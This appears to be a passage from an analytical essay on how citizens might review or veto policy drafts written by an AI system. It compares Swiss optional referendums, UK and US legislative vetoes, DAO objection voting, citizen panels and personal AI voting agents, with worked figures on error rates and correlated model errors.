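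For the last column, researchers could start with judges whom a disciplinary body had publicly found guilty of misconduct before an election, and compare their results with those of colleagues on the same ballot. Voters responded to a serious warning in one case on each of Cook County's 2020 and 2024 ballots and in two cases on Alaska's 2026 ballot, but not in the case of the poorly rated Nebraska judge. Five cases from three places are too few to settle the matter, and these five drew attention because they were unusual.

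A better test would be an experiment in which a state mailed its evaluations to randomly chosen precincts before the usual guide went out. If the yes vote there fell for badly rated judges but not for the others, voters would be using the evaluations to tell judges apart. If it fell for all the judges, the mailing would only have made voters more suspicious. If it didn't change, either few people had read the evaluations or those who did had already made up their minds.

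## Would it help to vote only on proposals that someone contests?

Retention elections put every judge on the ballot, including the many whom nobody opposes. Under the Swiss optional referendum, a law goes to a vote only if enough people object to it, and voters can ignore the rest.

### How the Swiss contest a law

After the Swiss parliament passes a law, opponents have 100 days from its publication to collect 50,000 signatures. If they do, the law goes to a popular vote, as Swissinfo's *How direct democracy has grown over the decades* explains, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides. According to socialreport.ch's *Initiated referenda*, people can challenge certain other federal decisions and open-ended treaties in the same way. The threshold was 30,000 signatures until 1977. Today's 50,000 is about 0.9% of the electorate. Eight of the 26 cantons can also demand a vote together,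 but they rarely do.

The vote normally comes before the law takes effect. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, thinks this helps opponents, because people are more willing to reject a law that isn't in force than one they have seen applied (reproduced in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*). A veto over AI drafts would therefore probably be stronger if every draft had to wait until the deadline for contesting it had passed, but this would also delay good drafts that nobody contests.

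The organisers are usually parties, unions and associations, since few individuals can collect 500 signatures a day. In 2024, six of the twelve federal questions were optional referendums. Unions contested a pension reform and a change to health financing, and the tenants' association contested two changes to tenancy law. Environmental groups opposed a motorway expansion, and small landscape-protection groups opposed an electricity law. Voters rejected the pension reform, the motorway expansion and both tenancy changes.

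Voters reject challenged laws less often over the long run. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) counts 209 optional referendums up to March 2024. Voters accepted 58% of these laws and rejected about 88. *Politics* (2020) counts 188 referendums up to the end of 2019, so there were about five a year between then and March 2024. These totals exclude laws that nobody challenged. Wolf Linder, a Swiss political scientist, put the share of eligible laws that opponents challenge at about 7%. If that share held throughout, around 3,000 laws and treaties have been open to challenge since 1874, and voters have stopped about 3% of them.

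Swiss citizens can't use the optional referendum to challenge ordinances, the detailed rules that the government issues under a law. Most of what an AI drafter wrote would resemble ordinances, so citizens would have to watch narrower and less interesting texts than those in the Swiss record.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two ways a legislature can supervise a bureaucracy. It can use "police patrols," which routinely inspect what agencies do, or "fire alarms," procedures that let affected people complain, so that it investigates only where someone has complained. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that Congress tends to favour alarms and avoid patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that this was a sensible use of its time rather than neglect.

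Citizens have even less time than members of Congress. In a patrol system, each citizen would read all 3,000 drafts in full, which would take more than a thousand hours a year. With a fire alarm, a few people watch the drafts in their own field, and everyone else reads only the drafts those people contest.

An alarm works only if someone raises it and someone else responds. According to Hall and Miler (2008), McCubbins and Schwartz held that aggrieved interests will "invariably" sound it, but political scientists know much less about when individual legislators decide to intervene. In the UK Parliament, much depends on whether anyone responds.

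### Parliament and Congress

Either House can annul a statutory instrument under the UK's negative procedure, but this almost never happens. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said in a 2016 lecture that Parliament had rejected 17 of 170,000 statutory instruments since 1950, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*. His count also includes instruments under the affirmative procedure. The House of Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979, according to the UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*. Hansard (2002) records one outright rejection by the Lords, of the rules for London's first mayoral election in 2000, and the Institute for Government finds none since.

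Few instruments come to a vote. According to Hansard, ministers laid 4,098 negative instruments before the Commons in the three parliamentary sessions from 1997 to 2000, and members voted on 18 of them, or 0.4%. A motion from the official Opposition is likely to get a debate, but one from an ordinary backbencher is not. Since the government controls most of the Commons' time, it can often let the 40 days run out on its own instrument. Peers get debates more easily but are reluctant to use the veto. They can instead pass a motion of regret, which leaves the instrument in force. After they blocked cuts to tax credits in 2015, the government threatened to limit their powers.

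Swiss petitioners can force a vote with 50,000 signatures, whether or not the government wants one. A citizen veto over AI drafts would need the same guarantee.

The US Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes it easier for an objection to reach a vote. Thirty senators can pull a resolution against an agency rule out of committee, opponents can't filibuster it, and a simple majority passes it. But both houses have to agree, and the president has to sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 rules overturned by October 2026: one in 2001, 16 in 2017–18, three in 2021 and 23 since January 2025. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) puts 22 of those 23 in 2025.

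| Veto | Period | Open to veto | Stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss optional referendum | 1874 to March 2024 | about 3,000 (estimate) | about 88 | about 3% |
| UK statutory instruments | 1950 to 2016 | 170,000 | 17 | 0.01% |
| US Congressional Review Act | 1996 to 2025 | 107,650 | 42 | 0.04% |

The American total comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *GAO database on rules and major rules* and leaves out some documents that Congress has since decided to treat as rules.

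The surge in 2025 probably reflects the change of president rather than worse rules from agencies. Presidents seldom want to strike down rules from their own agencies, so the Act works mainly when a new president and a friendly Congress can cancel what the last administration did. Donald Trump signed 38 of the first 42 disapprovals, according to Ballotpedia (2025). The Act is therefore mainly a risk to rules issued in the last months of a president's term, whether they are good or bad, and earlier rules are fairly safe.

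Congress also used the Act on older decisions. Its 60-day clock starts when an agency submits a rule, so anything an agency never submitted can stay open to challenge for years. In 2025, Congress used this to cancel federal land-management plans in Alaska, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. It also cancelled three waivers that had let California set its own vehicle emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, had said they weren't rules. In April 2026, it voted to cancel a more than three-year-old ban on mining in part of Minnesota (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). Critics in The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argue that using the Act this way breaks the law and unsettles decisions people have relied on. A public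 register that gave every AI draft a start date and a deadline would avoid the problem.

A drafter could resubmit a proposal that voters have struck down. The Act addresses the same problem by barring an agency from reissuing a disapproved rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law allows it. In August 2025, a federal appeals court interpreted those words for the first time, in a case about telephone companies. Congress had cancelled a broad privacy order in 2017, and the regulator later issued a narrower order on data breaches, which the cancelled order had also covered. The majority compared the two orders as wholes and found that they were not substantially the same. The dissenting judge compared only the parts on data breaches, found little change, and warned that agencies could now get around a veto with small edits. The majority's reasoning might also let a drafter split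 a vetoed proposal into pieces and submit each one separately. An AI drafter could do this in minutes, so a ban on resubmission would have to cover the parts of a draft as well as the whole.

### An organisation that runs on objections

Lido manages deposits of the cryptocurrency ether. It is a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), meaning that its members vote online with tradable tokens under rules written into software. Members once had to vote on every routine payment, and those votes often failed because too few people took part to reach the quorum. Lido's *Guide to Easy Track* presents its newer procedure as a cure for "the DAO getting tired of governance."

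Under Easy Track, a proposal, called a motion, passes unless holders of at least 0.5% of all tokens object within 72 hours. Members can still put a blocked motion to an ordinary vote. Lido's *Optimizing DAO Governance with Easy Track* says the objection threshold can never go above 5%, so a majority can't raise it far enough to make objecting impossible. But one wealthy holder can own 0.5% of the tokens and block a motion alone, whereas an objection in Switzerland takes fifty thousand voters.

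Lido also allows only 20 motions to be open at once. Since each lasts three days, about 2,400 motions can be opened a year, almost as many as the final rules US agencies published in 2025. With Switzerland's 100-day deadline, the same cap would allow only 73 a year. A government that wanted to limit an AI drafter's output would have to set the cap and the deadline together.

Lido's *Increasing number of active Easy Track motions run simultaneously* records a vote on raising the cap from an earlier limit of 12. The vote drew 1,469 voters but missed a quorum by 0.14% of the token supply.

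Lido's guide lists the kinds of motion people submit but not how many motions members have blocked, so we don't know how well Easy Track separates good motions from bad ones. Easy Track also works under easier conditions than a government would. Most motions concern grants and technical limits, and *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (2026) describes Lido's votes in general as close to unanimous, while citizens disagree far more about policy.

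Objection-based voting is also rare. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs and found it only at Lido and Frax Finance. Both let only approved people submit such proposals. Pahari and colleagues explain that without this restriction, an attacker could exhaust members by making them vet one harmful proposal after another. An AI drafter would be an approved proposer, so the restriction would not limit how many proposals it submitted.

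### How many votes would be left

Suppose an AI drafter submits 3,000 proposals a year, each 5,000 words long, and citizens vote four days a year on those that someone contests.

| Share contested | Votes a year | Votes per voting day | Hours to read the contested drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, about the Swiss share | 210 | 53 | 74 |
| 5% | 150 | 38 | 53 |
| 1% | 30 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.3% | 9 | 2 | 3 |

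The Swiss average about ten federal votes a year, according to Le News' *Swiss votes, initiatives and referenda* (2025). Only the last row of the table matches that number. If 1% of proposals were contested, citizens would have three times as many votes as the Swiss, though each ballot would still have no more than the nine questions that Swiss voters have faced in one day. If the drafter wrote 30,000 proposals, contesting even 0.3% of them would mean 90 votes a year.

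The people watching for bad drafts would save much less time. With a 100-day deadline, about 820 of the 3,000 drafts would be open to challenge on any given day.

A short ballot also limits how many bad drafts citizens can stop. If 300 of the 3,000 drafts are bad, as in the earlier invented examples, and people contest only 30, at least 270 bad drafts take effect. Even if all 30 contested drafts are bad and voters reject every one, discrimination can't exceed 10 points. The limit is 3 points with nine contests and 50 points with 150. To reach the 65 points of useful review, citizens would have to vote on at least 195 drafts a year, close to the number in the first row.

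So voters can have a light load and a good veto only if few drafts are bad to begin with. The threat of a challenge may help keep bad drafts rare, as the threat of losing office helped with judges. Leonhard Neidhart, a Swiss political scientist, argued in 1970 that the optional referendum had pushed politicians to consult interest groups before passing a law, so that fewer groups would want to fight it afterwards. An AI drafter that learned from past challenges might similarly learn to satisfy whoever can collect 50,000 signatures.

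### Harms that nobody contests

Commercial signature collectors in Switzerland charge several francs a name. At 5 francs each, 50,000 signatures cost 250,000 francs, before any campaign spending. Suppose one draft costs each of four million households 5 francs a year, and another costs ten companies 200,000 francs each. The first costs ten times as much in total, 20 million francs against 2 million. But the companies can pay for a petition with 25,000 francs each, while no household would give up an evening to save 5 francs.

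The tenancy votes of 2024 are evidence against this pessimism. Most Swiss households rent, and the two changes would have affected only some of them in any year, yet tenants forced both votes and won. They could do this because they already had an association with staff and paying members. Where no such body exists, a government could create one. Many American states fund a consumer advocate to represent households when electricity companies ask for higher prices. A similar office could have the right to send, say, ten AI drafts a year to a vote, provided that the people who run the drafter didn't choose the office's director.

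Some people can't contest a draft. About a quarter of Switzerland's residents, for example, are foreigners, who cannot sign a federal petition. Others won't object because they don't know they have a reason to, such as residents downstream of a tannery when the effects of a discharge limit take ten years to appear.

Random checks could help find bad drafts that nobody contests. Each year, officials could draw ten uncontested drafts by lot and put them on the ballot instead of letting them pass without a vote. Frequent rejections would show that people were missing bad drafts. But if 9% of uncontested drafts were bad, ten draws would contain only about one bad draft a year, so it would take a long time to learn anything from this check.

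### When objecting costs almost nothing

The filter works only if objections are rare, and AI tools are making them easier to write. In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 to find grounds for opposing a planning application and write the letter. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that campaigners for more housing feared such tools would clog the planning system, and a lawyer said he had seen AI-written objections citing cases that didn't exist. One of Objector's founders replied that it aimed to make planning fairer. She has a point, since neighbours have usually been unable to afford the experts that developers hire.

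The number of comments can also mislead officials about what the public thinks. In June 2025, the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles rejected rules meant to reduce the use of gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments came through an AI-powered advocacy platform, and that some of the people named as senders told the agency they hadn't written. The comments may not have decided the vote, because businesses and local politicians had also lobbied against the rules.

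A signature threshold is better protected than a comment box against one person with an AI tool, who can write 20,000 objections but would have to forge the signatures of 50,000 voters. Forgery is still a risk. In September 2024, Swiss newspapers reported that some paid collectors were suspected of inventing signatures on a large scale. Electronic signatures tied to a verified identity would make this harder, and the Swiss government said that November that it wanted limited trials of them. In September 2025, voters approved a state electronic identity with 50.4% of the vote in an optional referendum.

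Electronic signing would also let one person support many petitions in an evening. If each of Switzerland's about 5.5 million eligible voters signed one petition a year, they could force at most 110 votes. If each signed ten, they could force up to 1,100. Anyone who wanted to protect one bad draft could promote petitions against a hundred harmless ones and hope that voters were too busy to notice the bad one.

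Europe's experience suggests that making petitions easy to sign doesn't necessarily mean many will succeed. A European Citizens' Initiative obliges the European Commission to respond if a million people sign it, and people have been able to sign online since 2012. Organisers have registered more than a hundred initiatives, and most have fallen far short of a million signatures. Apparently it is still difficult to get strangers to care about a subject, even when signing takes a minute. But the Commission only has to reply to a successful initiative, so organisers have less reason to invest in one than they would if it could stop a law.

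A higher signature threshold or a refundable deposit would keep the number of votes down, but both would burden poor groups most. Voting each year on only the ten objections with the most signatures would keep the number of votes fixed, but popular grievances could crowd out a technical fault that few people understand.

Rationing signatures might be fairer, because rich and poor voters would have the same ration. If every voter could sign one petition a year and a tenth of them did, Switzerland would have at most 11 votes a year, close to its present load, however many objections AI systems wrote. But a voter who signed a petition in March could not sign one against a worse draft in October, and drafters could save their least popular proposals for the end of the year.

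## Could citizen panels or personal AI agents do the reviewing?

Petitions bring a draft to a vote only if somebody has noticed it. Randomly chosen citizens could look at every draft if they divided the work. Suppose a country has one million adults, who spend an average of two hours a year reviewing an AI drafter's 3,000 proposals. Those 2 million hours would be enough to give every draft its own panel of 100 people, with about 6.7 hours per member. The panels would have 300,000 seats a year, so each adult would serve about once every 3.3 years.

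Reading a 5,000-word draft takes twenty minutes to an hour, which leaves panellists most of a working day for questions and discussion. In a country with 40 million adults, staffing the same panels would require each adult to serve once every 133 years. But if the drafter wrote 30,000 proposals, adults in the smaller country would have to serve three times a year.

Expert help is harder to divide among panels than the reading is. Three thousand panels a year means starting about twelve every working day. Each would need a moderator, people to argue both sides, and probably a lawyer, since lay readers can't be expected to notice that a rule lacks a legal basis. Many of the advocates would have to come from the organisations that endorse proposals, which already have too few staff. If no other advocates came, the panel would hear only from whoever runs the drafter.

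### How far a panel can be off

A random sample of n people will usually differ somewhat from the public. The 95% margin of error is

**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

where p is the share of the public that would reject the draft. With 100 people and an evenly divided public, the margin is 9.8 points. If 60% of the public would reject a draft, a majority of the panel will reject it about 97% of the time. If 55% would, the figure drops to 82%. So panels would mostly go wrong on drafts that divide the public closely, and a government could send those to a second panel or a public vote.

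Refusals are a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that everyone invited takes part. If one person in ten accepts, filling 300,000 seats takes 3 million invitations a year, or three for every adult in the smaller country. The people who accept may also differ from those who refuse. If 60% of the public opposes a draft but its supporters are twice as likely as its opponents to accept an invitation, only about 43% of panellists will oppose it, and a larger panel would be just as skewed.

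Organisers can fill quotas by age, sex and education, but this won't help if the people keenest to serve in each group hold unusual views. Compulsory service, as for juries, would help more, though some members would resent being there.

### Oregon's review panels

Oregon has run a similar process, the Citizens' Initiative Review, since 2010. A panel of 20 to 24 registered voters, drawn at random to match the electorate's make-up, spends four or five days on one ballot measure. They question both campaigns and independent experts, then write a page with the main facts and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

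The panels only advise, and a commission chooses which measures they review. One of its criteria is whether there is money for a review, according to Public.Law's *ORS 250.139*. A panel of 24 that meets for four and a half eight-hour days takes 864 hours of citizens' time, more than the 667 hours in the example above. In a country of a million adults, reviewing all 3,000 drafts this way would take 2.6 hours per adult a year, so citizens' time might not be the main obstacle.

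*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled survey experiments on thirteen such panels in five states. The experiments randomly varied what 10,872 voters read, then tested them on true-or-false claims about the measure. About 60% of those who had seen the panel's page answered correctly, compared with 44% of those who had not. The paper also reports a gain of about 10 points, which would imply 54% rather than 60%. Reading only the panel's page, rather than only the official voter guide, raised correct answers from 44% to 50%.

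The gains were similar for Democrats and Republicans, and twelve of the thirteen pages improved accuracy. Of the 69 claims with enough respondents to test separately, voters' accuracy clearly improved on 33 and clearly worsened on three. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the improvements remained clear, but none of the declines did.

These experiments measured knowledge, not whether people's votes matched what they wanted. In the San Diego interviews about renewable energy, knowing more didn't detectably improve that match.

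*Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) argues that a panel gives busy voters a better shortcut than an endorsement, because voters can follow people like themselves who have studied the question. But few voters would read 3,000 pages from panels a year, so the panels would need the power to reject drafts themselves or to decide which few go to a public vote.

### Agents that speak for their users

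A personal AI agent would spare citizens even the occasional day of panel service. A citizen tells it what she cares about, and it votes or argues on her behalf. Its usefulness depends first on how well it predicts what she would have chosen.

Gudiño-Rosero tested such predictions on data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 participants compared pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the two main candidates' programmes, making 8,719 choices. He trained six language models on data from half the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education and political leaning.

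The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing participants prefer left-wing proposals and conservatives prefer conservative ones. They could also often predict a choice between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule cannot do. All six were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one.

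These were small or early models, including GPT-3.5, and today's would probably do better. An agent that had interviewed its user would also have more information about her than her age and education. But participants were choosing which of two proposals to prioritise, whereas a voter with a veto might want to block both or neither.

Two projects from 2026 gave agents more information. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. The agent then joins discussions without her, writes an opinion in her name and ranks possible joint statements. She can correct any of this later. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions.

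Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the first group and 0.649 for the second (1 means identical), although the second group had only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 agents' opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an agent that has no information about its user's view writes whatever its language model tends to produce on the subject.

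In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each participant tried three methods. In one, she debated with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed her and then debated in her place. In the last, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the budget alone.

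On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they debated directly, 6.9 with the agent and 6.1 with the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct debate. That figure matches one of their questionnaires, but it would be about 40% based on the ratings people gave during the process. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but some complained of losing control, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled."

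In 5,947 simulated debates, an agent also pulled the final budget closer to its user's preference if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four rival models. People who could afford a better model, or who knew how to instruct it, might therefore get more than an equal say. An agent that only casts a vote avoids this problem, since each vote counts once.

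Neither project measured the most important figure for a veto, which is how often an agent's vote would match the one its user would have cast after reading the proposal.

### What an error rate means over 3,000 votes

Even an agent that is right 85% of the time would cast many unwanted vetoes, because most drafts are probably acceptable to most users. The table is for a hypothetical user who would veto 300 of 3,000 drafts if she read them all, and whose agent is equally accurate on those and on the other 2,700.

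| Agent's accuracy | Wrong votes | Vetoes cast | Vetoes the user didn't want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.7% | 700 | 860 | 630 (73%) |
| 85% | 450 | 660 | 405 (61%) |
| 95% | 150 | 420 | 135 (32%) |
| 99% | 30 | 324 | 27 (8%) |

At 85%, most of the vetoes cast in her name would be mistakes. She would struggle to find them because checking all 660 would take 231 hours at ordinary reading speed.

These errors may matter much less across a whole country. Suppose 60% of a million citizens want to veto a draft, and each agent has an independent 15% chance of voting the wrong way. About 57% of the votes will be for the veto (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15), so the veto still passes.

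Now suppose all the agents run on one model, which misreads a clause in a way that makes the draft seem milder than it is. A quarter of the agents whose users want a veto vote against it, and the rest vote correctly. Accuracy is still 85%, because a quarter of the 60% who want a veto is 15%. But only 45% of the votes now favour the veto, so it fails. We therefore can't infer much about the result from accuracy unless we also know whether the errors mostly favour one side.

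### Errors that agents share

Language models make errors that lean in the same direction for whole groups of people. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested how well two models could predict Americans' votes in three presidential elections from details such as race, education and ideology. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but for some groups their predicted vote share was off by 10 percentage points or more.

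Asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer did not fix this, because the model repeated the same mistake. Instructing it to be fair could double a group's error. Withholding voters' education from one model cut its largest error for any education group by 64%, but withholding race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. Presidential votes are also easier to predict than votes on a discharge limit, because ideology largely predicts how people vote for president.

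Having citizens use models from different companies would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies.

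*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. To see what this means for a group, suppose every forecaster's errors are equally large and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average of k forecasts, as a share of one forecaster's variance, is

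**ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k**

When the correlation between models (ρ) is 0.77, averaging three of them removes only 15% of the variance, and averaging a million removes 23%. When ρ is 0.2, as it is for people, averaging three forecasters removes 53%, and averaging a million removes 80%.

On legal questions, a majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models with the right answer were sometimes outvoted.

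These tests had right answers, whereas citizens disagree about what they want. But an agent has to work out what a draft would do before it can judge whether its user would like it, and misreading the draft could affect supporters and opponents alike.

### Flagging drafts instead of voting

An agent could only pick out the drafts its user would want to read and leave the vote to her. Its mistakes would then do less damage. A wrongly flagged draft would waste about twenty minutes of her time, and the agent couldn't cast a vote she didn't choose.

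She still couldn't read everything a typical agent would flag. Even the 99% accurate agent in the table would flag 324 drafts, which would take 113 hours to read. The agent would have to rank them and show her perhaps the top twenty, which would take seven hours a year. A million users would still do 20 million readings, an average of more than 6,000 per draft, though most would be of a few controversial drafts.

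A user who trusts her agent may stop looking at drafts it doesn't show her, and if every agent rates a draft as dull, nobody will read it. Adding a few randomly chosen drafts to each user's list would guard against this with little extra reading. With 3,000 drafts, giving two random ones to each of a million users would provide about 667 readers per draft.

Habermolt uses flagging to correct agents that have already acted. Once a week, another AI system picks out something the agent did that might misrepresent its user, and emails her a link to review it. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Even when a user does correct her agent, the site doesn't change what the agent has already said for her in other discussions.

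### Advice and explanations

People can also ask an AI system for advice and then cast the vote themselves. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and asked it to recommend a party. They measured how well a party matched a voter as

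**match = −(w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + w₃ × |x₃ − z₃|)**

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores zero.

Gemini matched a slim majority of voters with a better-fitting party than the one they had voted for, but it risked giving just over 10% a worse match. People with little interest in politics or little formal education stood to gain most, which is encouraging because a long list of drafts would probably serve them worst.

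But Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the right-wing AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. If millions of people followed the same advice, this bias could shift an election, and none of them could detect it from their own recommendation. The study's measure of each vote also covers only three issues, and people have other reasons for choosing a party.

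There is less evidence on whether AI explanations help people understand what they are voting on. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who used a voting-advice chatbot tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But they were rating their own understanding, and frequent chatbot users reported larger gains. Gastil and colleagues' true-or-false questions would be a better test. Researchers could give some voters an AI explanation of a ballot measure, others a citizen panel's page and others only the official guide, then ask them all the same questions.

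An explanation can also persuade. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) in which conversations with AI systems changed voters' preferences. Lin and colleagues had the systems argue for a candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The systems relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong. An AI explainer that hasn't been told to take sides might sway people less, but voters couldn't easily tell whether theirs had been.

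### Is a delegated veto still the citizen's own?

Supporters of AI agents point out that people can't attend to most decisions. Low and colleagues argue that an agent gives its user some influence over decisions she would otherwise have no say in. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could take part in technical debates that would require training, or in discussions that use confidential information. They want agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them. On this view, agents should be compared with no participation at all, since few people would have read the drafts themselves.

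Enríquez and colleagues want AI to summarise, translate and ask questions, and to leave the judging to people. They fear that citizens who hand over the work of forming opinions will get worse at it. They also think much of the value of deliberation comes from people changing their minds as they listen to one another, which people can't do if an agent takes their place. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study revised their own budgets slightly less when an agent debated for them, by 13.9 points on average instead of 15.4. The difference is small, but even when participants debated for themselves, they debated with AI agents rather than other people.

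Delegating votes to other people has a poor record too. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which groups whose members could delegate their votes did worse than both groups where everybody voted and groups where members could abstain. Participants had trouble judging who deserved their vote. An AI agent may be easier to judge in one respect, since a user can test it on questions she has already answered, but by Downs's reasoning she has little incentive to do so.

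The answer may depend on whether the user already has a view. An agent that knows its user wants cleaner rivers, and would reject a draft that made them dirtier, could give her control over drafts she hasn't read. This would be the kind of control that Pettit's editor has over the articles she lets through. But the decision on many drafts will depend on trade-offs the user has never considered, such as how many tannery jobs a cleaner river is worth. The agent then has no opinion of hers to report and has to supply one, and the similar opinions on Habermolt suggest it would come from the underlying model.

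Low and colleagues themselves warn that agents could distort decisions while creating the appearance of broad participation. If every voter's agent cast a vote on a veto, turnout would be 100%, even if no person had looked at the draft. Publishing how many people had opened the draft, or had confirmed their agent's vote, would at least show the gap between turnout and human involvement.

### When drafter and reviewer share a maker

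The appearance of scrutiny would be most misleading if the same model wrote and reviewed the drafts. Suppose 100 drafts each contain a legal mistake, and an independent reviewer would catch 80 of them. A reviewer that shares the misunderstanding behind 50 of the mistakes would miss all 50. Even if it caught 80% of the rest, it would find only 40, and 60 faulty drafts would get through instead of 20.

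Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same wrong answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was especially strong for models from its own company. A government could require the drafter and any official reviewer to come from different companies, but accurate models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so this would only reduce the problem.

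A company could also have a conflict of interest if its models both wrote a country's policies and cast the citizens' vetoes, since it would have influence over both the proposals and the check on them. The company might not intend any bias, but citizens would have to take its word for that, including on drafts about subjects such as the taxation of AI companies. Banning that company from supplying official agents wouldn't stop people from asking its chatbot for advice at home.

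Citizen panels could check the agents by reviewing a small sample of drafts, which would cost far less than reviewing them all. Each year, officials could pick 30 drafts at random and give each to a panel of 100 people who already have agents. Panellists would read the draft and vote privately before any discussion, and researchers would compare each vote with the vote cast by that person's agent. That would give 3,000 comparisons a year, enough to estimate the agents' accuracy to within a percentage point or two and to see whether their errors favoured the drafter. The comparisons wouldn't reveal faults that both the panellists and their agents missed, so some panels would also need a lawyer who had no part in writing the draft.
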